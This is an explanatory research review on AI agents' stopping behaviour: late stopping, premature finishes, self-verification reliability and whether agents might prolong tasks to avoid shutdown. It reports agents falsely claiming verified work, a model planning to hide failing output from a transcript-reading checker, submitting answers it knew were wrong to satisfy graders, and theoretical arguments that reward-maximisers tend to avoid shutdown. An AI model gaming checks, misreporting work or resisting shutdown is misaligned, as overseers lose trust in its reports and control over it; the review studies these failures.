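*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate desktop programs such as Word and Excel. Over three weeks, eight blind people gave 1,258 commands to an agent based on GPT-5. The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models. An agent ended each attempt by outputting "done".

Across the five models, 2,148 attempts completed only part of the task. The researchers found a termination failure in 410 of these (19.1 per cent). For GPT-5 alone, they found one in 76 of 431 (17.6 per cent).

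The category combines stopping too early, continuing without changing anything and repeating the same action, and the paper gives no separate counts, so these figures are not rates of late stopping. In one attempt, an agent created a new Excel sheet as instructed but never output "done" and kept pressing the same control, which added more sheets. The count also leaves out attempts that succeeded after needless extra steps, and loops that made no progress at all, which the researchers classed as complete failures. The 410 cases make up 6.5 per cent of all 6,290 attempts.

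*Termination Lag* (2026) measures late stopping more directly, in agents that fix software bugs. It finds the step at which each agent first produced a correct fix and counts the steps that followed. In the main tests, a median of 35 to 60 per cent of the steps in a successful run came after that point. In a 40-step run, that would put the first correct fix between steps 16 and 26. The agents spent most of the later steps checking the fix and exploring the code.

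The agent didn't know its fix was correct when it wrote it, so some of this checking was reasonable. But later edits sometimes broke a correct fix. The study covers five models and two agent frameworks, with one run per task.

*Incident-Arena* (2026) reports similar damage in agents that repair faults in running computer systems. The agents had an hour for each task, but they typically took their first correct action after 3.3 minutes and the remaining ones almost immediately afterwards. In 329 episodes, they then undid their own success and failed a safety check. In 145 of these, the agent moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time. In 38, it fixed a connection limit and then raised it too far.

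Agents that declared the repair finished within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that waited five minutes or more. This held on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, by an average of 20 percentage points. Because the comparison is within each task, harder tasks don't explain the difference. However, an agent may also wait because it can see that something is still wrong, so the delay may not have caused the failures. Other agents stopped too early, before the system had recovered.

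Needless checking can also use up the space an agent needs to finish. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that the model often performed "redundant self-verification" when using tools. This made its runs so long that they often exceeded the 128,000 tokens the model can process at once, which lowered its scores. The problem was worst in tasks that required using the code-hosting site GitHub or controlling a web browser.

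The report doesn't say how often this happened. DeepSeek limited the length of the model's output during training, but the limit may have had less effect in these tests because the model had not trained with the tools they used.

Some agents run long because they start on work that nobody requested. *Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) analysed millions of coding sessions at Google. Programmers often leave "TODO" comments that refer to a numbered bug report, and many remain in the code long after the bug is fixed. Agents encountered such comments in 13 per cent of the sessions in which they read files.

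The agents ignored the comment 94 per cent of the time. In the other 6 per cent, they looked into the bug or tried to fix it, and in 83 per cent of those cases the developer hadn't asked them to. If each session counts once, these detours affected about 0.6 per cent of file-reading sessions.

The detours were rare, but sessions with one had 70 per cent more steps and 77 per cent more tokens, and developers waited about twice as long. These figures are adjusted for the developer, the type of task, the number of files read and several other factors. The bug was already closed in 41 per cent of the unrequested detours and still open in another 57 per cent. Working on an open bug may be useful, but it still prolongs the task the developer assigned.

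### A search tool that fails on purpose

To study whether agents stop when work is hopeless, Zhang and colleagues controlled when a search tool failed. In this experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled that Barlow was in a band but kept searching.

Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. There were six versions of the tool. One always worked and one always failed. Three failed at first, for one, two and three results respectively, and then worked. The last worked for two results and then failed. This mix penalised both giving up too quickly and never giving up.

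The researchers measured the agent's judgment, beliefs and actions separately. For beliefs, they used the estimates of success described earlier. For judgment, after each result they asked the model, again on a separate copy of the conversation, whether that result was useful or useless. They then compared the replies with what the agent did next.

The models identified the failures. When the tool always failed, every model whose judgments the researchers recorded labelled 97 to 100 per cent of the results useless. When first shown a paragraph containing a necessary fact, most models labelled it useful 77 to 98 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57 per cent of the time, so the models weren't simply labelling everything useless.

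But the models rarely acted on these judgments. After calling five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on only 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B on 1 of 282, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never stopped either, although it got 114 of 284 questions right when forced to answer at that point.

The three smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gained less from stopping. They were right 15 to 17 per cent of the time when made to answer after five useless results, compared with at most 7 per cent when they carried on. Carrying on also took about 2.5 more tool calls.

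Qwen3-8B might have kept searching because it overestimated its chance of success if it continued. But Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chance of success if it answered immediately, and it usually kept searching anyway. It answered at only 267 of the 2,443 decision points where its own estimates favoured answering.

### Comparing agents at the same step

If an agent answers more often after five useless results than after two, it may be responding to the results, or it may just be more likely to answer later in an episode. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues compare agents that have taken the same number of steps but have different histories.

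For example, after four results, one agent may have judged all four useless. Another may have judged them useless, useful, useless and useless. Both have just seen a useless result, but the first has more evidence that the tool is broken. If accumulated failures lead agents to stop, the first should be more likely to answer. The researchers measure this with

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful).

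They calculate the difference at each step after three to six results and combine the values. In simulations, Δ was about zero for agents that stopped at a fixed step or at the deadline. It was positive for agents that stopped after a set number of useless results in a row, as long as that number was within the budget.

For the four open models, Δ ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative value can be reasonable, because an agent that found something useful earlier has better grounds for answering. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of useless results separately from the effect of earlier useful ones. For the three smallest models, each additional useless result lowered the probability of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so repeated failure didn't make these agents more likely to stop.

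The researchers defined Δ after seeing some of their results, which could have led them to choose a measure that suited the data. So they wrote down their predictions, tested them on 300 new questions, and found the same pattern.

### Giving the agent more information

The original prompt left out the budget and the penalty for not answering, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether more information would help. The table shows the average percentage success rate across the six versions of the tool, with Δ in brackets.

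| What the researchers changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.2 (−0.11) | 26.3 (−0.02) | 44.8 (−0.06) | 50.9 (−0.07) |
| Allowed answers from memory | 21.3 (−0.16) | 26.9 (−0.19) | 42.3 (−0.32) | 51.7 (+0.01) |
| Allowed this and stated the budget | 32.8 (−0.18) | 31.2 (−0.10) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 58.1 (0.00) |
| Also stated a price per call | 32.6 (−0.18) | 31.7 (−0.17) | 45.8 (−0.19) | 57.5 (+0.09) |
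| Allowed answers from memory and stated a stopping rule | 20.6 (−0.31) | 26.7 (+0.09) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 52.6 (+0.08) |
| Showed a running count of useless results | 36.0 (−0.24) | 26.6 (−0.14) | 42.6 (−0.15) | not tested |
| Enforced the stopping rule | 23.7 (+0.33) | 32.8 (+0.37) | 47.4 (+0.33) | 57.2 (+0.33) |
| Enforced the rule and stated the budget | 37.5 (+0.21) | 33.7 (+0.27) | 47.8 (+0.20) | 57.8 (+0.19) |

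Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55 per cent of questions before seeing any genuine result.

Telling the models their budget raised every model's success rate, but the three smallest often waited until the deadline to answer. When the tool always failed, they gave 51 to 79 per cent of their answers on the last possible action. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions moved the median answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls per question rose from 7.0 to 14.4, and none of the three models became noticeably more successful.

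Waiting did not lower the agents' scores, because calls carried no penalty and an answer on the last action counted as much as an earlier one. The researchers therefore also ran a version in which they told the agents that a correct answer earned 1 point and each search or lookup lost 0.05 points. The smallest models still tended to answer at the deadline, while Qwen3-32B became somewhat more responsive to the evidence.

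With the price, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on 200 questions rose from 51.8 to 66.3 per cent, above the 61.1 per cent it reached with the enforced rule. The comparison somewhat favours the price, because the researchers had fixed some formatting problems before that run. When the tool always failed, the model answered 98.5 per cent of the time. But the price didn't make it stop in response to the evidence, since at any given step a longer series of failures made it hardly more likely to answer.

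The stated rule required agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B only partly followed it, and the other two models answered early regardless of their own judgments. Showing a running count didn't make agents stop after long series of failures either. It greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B's success rate, but only because the model answered earlier in general.

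Agents were more likely to abandon the broken tool when they had another one to try. In a separate test, the researchers added a slower backup search tool that always worked. When the main tool always failed, Qwen3-32B had switched by the fourth action on 95 per cent of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B on 49 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B on 17 per cent.

Qwen3-8B could therefore abandon a failing tool, although it almost never answered from memory after five useless results. It seems to have more trouble ending the task than leaving the tool. Models that switched usually did so after the first useless result, so even here switching didn't usually depend on repeated failures.

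### Making the agent stop

Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search and lookup actions after five "useless" judgments in a row, so the agent can only finish. This requires no training. It raised the success rates of the four open models by 2.6 to 6.4 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent. When the researchers doubled the budget, the median answer still came after the same number of actions.

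Positive values of Δ are expected for the enforced rule, because the rule itself stops the agent after a series of useless results. To test whether the timing of the stop matters, the researchers ran the same rule on random labels that marked results as useless about as often as the model did. The model's own judgments did better, but only by 1.1 to 2.9 points. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the random labels produced more than half of the improvement, so much of the benefit for these two models came from making them answer at all rather than from stopping them at the right moment.

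Collecting the judgments also takes three to five extra model calls per question. If each call counted the same as a search, stating the budget would be the better option. The researchers avoided most of these calls by using keywords to find judgments in the agent's written reasoning. For three of the four open models, this kept success within one point of the original rule. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes its judgments down.

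The rule's largest weakness is its threshold of five, which the researchers chose for tools that recover within three failures. When they tested a tool that recovered after five, the rule often stopped agents just before useful results arrived. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0 to 19.7 per cent and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7 to 29.0 per cent. Choosing a threshold would be harder in practice because developers rarely know how long a real tool will take to recover.

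The main findings held in a second task, in which agents checked whether claims were true. The enforced rule raised success in that task by 12.9 to 20.1 points, partly because a random guess was right half the time.

The problem was less extreme when the failures were more realistic. In one test, the broken tool returned paragraphs that were on topic but didn't contain the necessary facts. The models called 84 to 97 per cent of them useless. After judging five in a row useless, they answered on 2 to 23 per cent of questions, more often than when the results were unrelated. The experiment didn't cover outdated or partly correct information, which real tools can also return.

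### Stronger models, reasoning and search training

Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model tested as an agent, was a partial exception. When the tool always failed, it answered 69 of 100 questions without help. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if the failures had begun with the third result.

Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 often continued too long. The enforced rule stopped it on 65 of the 100 questions, and on 29 of those the model had used up its budget when run without the rule. With the rule, its success rate on the failing tool rose from 40 to 51 per cent. Across all six versions of the tool, the gain was only 2.2 points, which could be chance with so few questions.

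With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B more often gave up on a tool that always failed, but it also answered early when the tool was about to recover. When the tool always failed, the model answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions, compared with 11 per cent with reasoning off. If the tool failed twice and then worked, the reasoning model answered before seeing any genuine result on 47 per cent of questions, and Δ was close to zero. Reasoning still raised the success rate across four versions of the tool from 46.4 to 54.0 per cent, but lowered it from 57.6 to 52.5 per cent when the prompt stated the budget.

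Zhang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine. Its reward depended only on the final result. When the search tool always failed, the model answered after one or two searches on 27 per cent of questions and used up its budget on 45 per cent. At any given step, a longer run of failures didn't make the model more likely to answer.

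This shows that outcome-based training doesn't guarantee sensible stopping, but it doesn't show that the training caused the problem. When the tool always failed, Search-R1 answered 53 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, which didn't have the search training, answered 52 per cent. The two used different prompts, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of training. Search-R1 also called 89 per cent of genuine results useless, so its judgments are a poor guide to when it should have stopped.

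### Other explanations for needless searching

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, propose that agents misjudge results because the search was their own, a tendency they call *inertia bias*. They collected 245 cases in which a web search returned irrelevant results, so the right response was to search again with a different query. The conversation either showed the model making the search itself or presented the same results as outside information. Most models rejected the irrelevant results 15 to 30 per cent more often when they were presented as outside information.

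In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, models that could see their own searches made accurate judgments when asked. The inertia test instead infers a model's judgment from its next action, so a model that recognises a result as irrelevant but opens the page anyway counts as having misjudged it. The findings appear to conflict, but both make sense if a model's own history affects what it does more than what it says when asked. The results may also differ because the unrelated paragraphs in the broken-tool experiment were easier to reject than real search results.

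Whatever the cause, agents seem to do better when they judge their work without seeing their earlier steps. The agent in *From Inertia to Objectivity* filters search results this way and checks its reasoning in a similar way before answering. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on the GAIA test from 54.9 to 61.8 per cent, and the agent used 33 per cent fewer tokens than the system it was built on.

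Another explanation is that search results rarely indicate that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Giving nine models a search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent. But the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent.

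The researchers varied the maximum number of searches for one model, o4-mini, from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at around seven, but it became steadily worse at declining unanswerable ones as the limit rose. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high improved accuracy by only half a point and almost tripled the cost of each correct response.

Only 13 to 22 per cent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question was unanswerable. Models declined to answer 89 to 99 per cent of the time when a search returned only such documents, but 16 to 20 per cent of the time when it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer. The questions differed between the two cases, so the documents may not account for the whole difference. Adding ten artificial documents per question that pointed out the problem raised the rate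 of correct refusals only from 50.2 to 53.8 per cent, perhaps because searches seldom found them.

Changing the prompt worked better. Telling the models that they could decline, giving them examples, or first asking them whether the question was answerable raised correct refusals to between 60 and 63 per cent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points. But misleading documents can't explain the broken-tool results, because those models identified the documents as useless and continued anyway.

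In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that a long failed search isn't simply a failure to stop. They tested six open models on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents with the relevant ones marked by people. Depending on the model, 77.5 to 93.6 per cent of searches found no new relevant document. After an agent had found a document that could support the answer, 58 to 74 per cent of its later searches added nothing.

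Failed attempts lasted about two to three times as long as successful ones, mostly because agents kept searching after they last found anything useful. Liu, Mao and colleagues describe this as "rational continuation", because the agent still lacks the answer. But many fruitless searches in a row are evidence that the approach isn't working. Whether continuing is rational depends on what the agent could do instead.

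Stopping would have saved time and computing costs for the agents that Liu, Mao and colleagues studied, but it would have gained few correct answers. On 366 questions, some agents found a document that could support the answer and others didn't, and those that didn't were right only 2.2 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, was right 40 per cent of the time when forced to answer without the broken tool, because it often knew the answer already. Liu, Mao and colleagues estimated that a limit of 20 searches would have kept at most 86 to 92 per cent of each agent's correct answers.

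An agent that doesn't know the answer and can't find it may do best to say so. *AgentAbstain* (2026) studies this choice more broadly, including when agents should ask for clarification or hold back from a harmful action. It points out that an agent may discover the reason to stop only after it has started using its tools, when it may already have done something it can't undo.

The broken-tool experiment gave no credit for admitting failure. Forcing Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer produced 114 correct answers, but no correct answer on the other 170 questions. An agent that ran out of actions without answering could have been safer for a user who would act on a wrong answer.

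## When is more checking worth it, and why do agents also stop too early?

Checking lets an agent catch errors before it submits its work, but it wastes steps if the work is already correct. The agent usually can't tell whether errors remain, so how much it should check depends on how likely an error is, how well its checks work, how much harm an error would do, and how many steps a check takes.

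### A rule for checking again

Suppose an agent has completed a piece of work and can either submit it or check it once more. Let p be the probability that the work is wrong and q the probability that a check finds and fixes an error, if there is one. Let L be the loss from submitting wrong work and c the cost of a check. One more check avoids an expected loss of p × q × L, so it is worthwhile when

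pqL > c.

If the check finds nothing, an error becomes less likely. The new probability is

p(1 − q)/(1 − pq).

The top of the fraction is the probability that the work is wrong and the check misses the error. The bottom is the probability that the check finds nothing, assuming correct work always passes.

For example, let p = 0.2, q = 0.5, L = 1 and c = 0.01. The table shows what happens as an agent's checks keep finding nothing.

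| Check | Probability of an error beforehand | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Second | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Third | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| Fourth | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Fifth | 0.015 | 0.008 |

Only the first four checks are worth doing. A more serious error justifies more checks, but not in proportion to the loss. If the loss is ten times as large, seven checks are worth doing.

If extra steps carry no penalty, another check is always worth doing, because the expected gain shrinks but never reaches zero. An agent trained only on final results, without discounting or a step penalty, can therefore judge its work well and still have no reason to finish promptly.

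Even free checks can do harm if they lead the agent to change correct work, as happened to some of the agents that repaired software and computer systems. If each check has a probability h of breaking correct work, checking again is worthwhile only when

pqL > c + (1 − p)hL.

With h = 0.02 and no other cost, checks stop paying after about three.

### When a repeated check adds nothing

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, so the next check is just as likely to catch an error that the last one missed. This is reasonable if the agent tries new inputs or compares its work with a different source, but wrong if it reruns its own test, because a test that misses an error once will usually miss it every time. In the example, the probability of an error would stay at 0.111 after the first clean result, however often the agent repeated the test. An agent that treated four such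 results as independent would estimate it at 0.015, about a seventh of the correct value.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that made this mistake. They asked Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, to design a games-console chip whose video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. The agent couldn't see the reference, so it wrote its own simulation of the console to compare against. Genuine repairs removed most of the mismatch. The agent then compared frame 60 of its simulation with frame 40 of the chip's output, found no difference, and took this as proof of success.

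The harness prompted the agent to recheck every requirement before finishing. The agent spent seven more turns using the same comparison and again reported a perfect match, but the grader marked 123 of the 61,440 pixels wrong. In a different harness, the same model fixed the remaining defect and passed every test.

This pattern went beyond one task. The agent failed 45 of the 63 tasks in that benchmark and wrote a final report in 35 of those failures. In all 35 reports, it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three cases, it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something other than its work, such as its own test software. Each time, its work failed the grader's test for that item.

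The harness's request to check again appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, but it didn't determine the outcome in any of the paired runs the researchers read closely. There were only a few of those pairs, and the review of final reports covered only failures, so neither result shows how much a clean check is worth in general.

### How reliable are agents' own checks?

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for ten models. The agents typed commands in a terminal to complete 89 tasks, with three runs per task. The researchers found the first point in each run at which the agent had a complete solution, recreated that solution in a fresh copy of the environment, and ran the official tests on it. They could then compare the result of the agent's first round of checks with the official test results.

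The agents checked their solutions 99.53 per cent of the time without being instructed to. But the first round of checks detected only 61.43 per cent of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36 per cent of the errors they detected. When the checks found no problem, the solution was correct 51.52 per cent of the time. The table gives rounded percentages for four of the models and the average for all ten.

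| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Correct when checks found no problem | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20 | 72 | 25 | 44 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 58 | 71 | 67 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 75 | 64 | 79 |
| Average of ten | 32 | 61 | 49 | 52 | 57 |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their own errors, perhaps because they made fewer obvious ones. But a solution that passed their checks was still more likely to be correct, mainly because more of their first solutions were correct.

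We can use these figures to roughly estimate the values in the stopping rule. On average, q is about 0.30, the detection rate times the repair rate, and p is about 0.48 after a clean first round. With L = 1 and c = 0.01, another check of the same quality would gain about 0.15, many times c. An agent that stopped at the first clean result would therefore stop much too early if it had a genuinely different check to try.

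Later checks seem to help. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on average between the first complete solution and the final one. Fixing errors found in the first round accounts for roughly 19 of those points, so the agents probably caught other errors later. The 52 per cent figure describes solutions that had passed the first round of checks but that the agents could still improve before finishing.

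The measurements depend on labels from three language models, whose accuracy ranged from 77 to 87 per cent on 20 runs with labels corrected by people. All ten agents used the same harness, so the rates might differ with other harnesses.

### Agents that end long tasks too early

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to stop before the work is done. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long terminal tasks, such as reproducing a research result or repairing a data pipeline, with a 90-minute limit per run. A hidden grader scored each run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress, and a task counted as solved at 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that score.

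The researchers sorted 660 unsolved runs by how they ended, although their totals imply that 732 were unsolved. In 518 of the 660 (79 per cent), the agent was still working when time ran out. In 124 (19 per cent), the agent ended the run itself, and software faults ended the rest. Agents ended at most 50 runs themselves after solving the task, so at least 71 per cent of the runs they ended were unsolved.

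The 518 runs that reached the time limit ended with the work unfinished, so they weren't late stops. They also don't show that those agents would have known when to stop, since some might have declared completion too early if they'd had more time.

When agents ended runs themselves, their average scores ranged from 0.11 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code. Runs that reached the time limit averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. So agents that stopped themselves hadn't always made less progress than those that ran out of time. A low score also doesn't explain why an agent stopped, since it may have misjudged its progress or given up.

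Li, Li and colleagues use the term "false finishes" for the 14 self-ended runs that scored at least 0.75. Seven of these runs came from different models working on the same task, and they stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. The task itself is a likely cause, because so many models stopped at a similar point. Most of the score in this benchmark depends on hidden tests with harder inputs than the visible examples, so an agent could pass every visible test and still not have finished the task.

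### Early stopping in Claude models

Early stopping also occurs outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 notes that people who used the model before its release in May reported "excessive hesitation and early stopping". They said it often paused to ask unnecessary questions and sometimes told users to go to bed. The card gives no rate for these behaviors, and it notes that not all of the feedback matched Anthropic's measurements.

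Before publication, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card with the company's internal discussions. The review mentions a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation. It adds that researchers had reported evidence from the model's internal activity "suggesting awareness of the shortcut", and recommends that the card make this connection more explicit. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" but didn't publish examples or figures for the pattern, so the evidence is hard to assess.

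Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it had completed a task. That is progress on one harmful form of early stopping, but an agent can still stop early honestly, for example by asking an unnecessary question.

### Requiring evidence before the agent finishes

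A harness can block the finish action until the agent supplies evidence, rather than relying on the agent's judgement. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a version of this called *evidence-carrying termination*.

The designer first lists what the answer must contain. For each item, the agent names the tool results that support its answer and the calculation that connects them. An ordinary program then checks that those results are in the log, that the tool calls succeeded, and that the results cover the right subject and dates. It also repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the program reports why and the episode continues.

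Liu compared this method with three others on 22 tasks built from invented data. Each task had two starting points, one where the agent already had everything it needed and one where something was missing. Each method ran three times from each starting point, for a total of 66 runs of each kind. An answer counts as supported if the recorded tool results justify it.

| What decides whether the agent may finish | Unsupported finishes from incomplete starts | Needless continuations from complete starts | Supported finishes from all 132 starts |
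|---|---|---|---|
| An existing critic program | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| The same critic, with one attempt at recovery | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| A language model that reads the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Compared with the critic that could attempt recovery, the evidence requirement eliminated 40 early stops. It added an average of 0.90 turns and 4,653 tokens per run.

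The program blocks any answer it can't verify, which makes the zero less impressive. Supported finishes rose only from 92 to 97. Judging from these figures, agents with incomplete starts reached a supported answer in 31 of 66 runs under the new method, compared with 26 under the critic. In the new method's other 35 runs, the agent never produced an answer the program accepted. The requirement therefore mostly replaced unsupported answers with no answer, which is an improvement when acting on a wrong answer is harmful.

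The method also depends on a complete list of requirements and an accurate log. Many tasks have no such list, and the console-chip task shows how hard it can be for an agent to write its own. If a search tool returns a false statement, the agent can cite it from the log and still pass.

Judging completion from text that the agent controls is also risky. In one run that Anthropic describes, the harness used a language model to read the end of Opus 4.8's transcript and send the agent back to work if tests appeared to be failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind this check and decided that the rejection was mistaken. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part that the checker read. Cases like this were very rare.

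### Poor judgement, or a reward for looking finished?

One explanation for both late and early stops is that agents are bad at judging whether their work is complete, which can cause both faults in the same agent. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that unfinished work is done. Over 50 steps, it will stop early 64 per cent of the time, because one mistaken decision ends the episode. If it also has only a 20 per cent chance of recognising finished work at each step, it will take an average of four unnecessary steps after completing a task.

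In Liu's experiment, the language model that read the full record made both kinds of error, accepting 18 unfinished attempts and holding back 21 finished ones. The weak checks that Luo and colleagues measured and the misplaced confidence in Kimi K3's final reports also fit this explanation.

But poor estimates can't explain every case. In the experiment with the broken search tool, some models kept searching even when answering was the better choice by their own estimates. An accurate estimate has little effect if training hasn't linked it to the finish action, or if extra steps carry no penalty.

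Agents may also stop too early because training rewards work that looks complete. A grader that examines only part of a task will sometimes reward a wrong answer. If it catches a fraction g of the errors, the expected gain in reward from another check falls from pqL to pqgL. With g = 0.2 in the earlier example, the gains from the first three checks become 0.020, 0.011 and 0.006. Only two checks are then worthwhile under the training reward, although four would be worthwhile for the user. The same kind of grader could instead encourage late stopping if it gave credit for visible checks whether or not they were useful.

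These explanations make different predictions about what an agent knows when it stops. If its estimate is poor, it probably stops because it missed the defect. If training has taught it to satisfy a grader, it may stop even when it has evidence of a defect, especially one the grader is unlikely to see.

Opus 4.8 provides some evidence for the second possibility. In about 0.1 per cent of its training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic warns that this may mean the model prioritizes appearing to succeed over succeeding. The reported signs that it was aware of stopping early also support this reading.

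Its outward behaviour was more reassuring. Anthropic gave models records of flawed coding work and asked them to summarise it as if it were their own. Opus 4.8 left out important problems in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 27.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. So more reasoning about graders didn't lead to less honest reports in this test. However, the records were shorter than many real sessions, and the test doesn't show why a model would stop, because it only measured how the model described the work afterwards.

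Agents could also stop too early because training penalises each step too heavily. If the penalty in the earlier example were 0.05 per check, only two checks would be worthwhile, even though the user's actual burden of 0.01 per check would justify four. This could happen even if the agent judged its work accurately and wasn't trying to impress a grader. A limit on how much text the model can process could have a similar effect. If episodes that exceed the limit fail, training favours finishing before reaching it, and the habit might persist in a harness that removes the limit.

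Poor estimates are currently the better-supported explanation for early stops in terminal tasks, where several studies found that agents missed errors or trusted inadequate tests. The evidence that training rewarded appearances comes mostly from one developer's account of one model. None of these studies trained the same model with graders that caught different shares of its errors, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from the difficulty of judging the work.

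## Do agents prolong tasks to keep themselves running?

An agent that carries on after it knows its work is done may be following a habit or pursuing more reward. It could also prefer to keep operating, which would be more worrying because such an agent might resist being switched off. All three causes can produce the same trajectory. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the agent gains by continuing, or what happens after it finishes, and see whether its behaviour changes.

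### What each explanation predicts

A habit forms when training reinforces an action, such as re-checking, that often came before a reward. The policy then repeats the action in similar situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can earn high reward this way without representing reward at all. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* only to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. An agent that prefers to keep running would choose to run longer even if that earned no reward.

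| Situation | Habit | Reward-seeking | Preference for continued operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps earn nothing, and finishing ends the run | Continues until further training weakens the habit | Has no reason to continue | Continues |
| Extra steps earn nothing, and finishing brings a new task | Continues as before | Finishes promptly to earn reward on the new task | Has no reason to delay |
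| Extra steps earn reward, and finishing brings a new task | Continues as before | Does whichever pays more | Has no reason to delay |

Suppose each completed task earns a reward of 1 and the agent has 100 steps. The agent earns 20 if it finishes each task in 5 steps and 10 if it takes 10 steps per task. A reward-seeking agent that understood this would finish promptly, but an agent with a habit of re-checking would still re-check.

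These predictions depend on what counts as continuing. One conversation with a language model can end while the same model keeps working in many others. If each new task starts in a new conversation, an agent that prefers to extend the current conversation would still delay finishing, but one that prefers to keep the model in use would not.

An agent that finishes tasks promptly could still prefer to keep running. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may seek a grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. A model that preferred to stay in use might therefore finish every task on time to earn approval.

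Of the cases described so far, the agents that kept querying a search tool they had judged useless fit the habit explanation best. A preference for continued operation wouldn't explain why some of them mostly ignored a working backup tool, since using it would have kept the episode going just as well. But the researchers didn't vary what happened after the agent answered, so they can't rule out that preference.

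### Why most rewards can favour staying on

Even an agent that only pursues reward may do better by avoiding shutdown, because shutdown prevents it from doing anything else. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model shutdown as a terminal state where the agent loops forever, as in the correction for survival bias, except that the loop can carry any reward, not just zero.

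The main result concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless run. This average depends only on where they end up, because any reward they collect on the way becomes negligible.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a house with three rooms, where it can move freely or stay in one room forever. Shutdown and the three rooms each have a different reward per step: 1, 2, 3 or 4. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, and shutdown gets the highest in 6 of them. In the other 18, the best policy is to avoid shutdown and stay in the room with the highest reward.

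The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms makes that room the best choice. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, at least as many favour avoiding shutdown as favour choosing it.

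The result applies to *Pac-Man*, where being caught by a ghost leads to a game-over state. Avoiding the ghosts leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's real score.

The theorem requires a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues also prove a similar result for every discount factor, but under a stricter symmetry condition in which the options available after one action must contain a copy of those available after the other. They left open whether the main result about optimal behaviour extends from average reward to discount factors just below 1.

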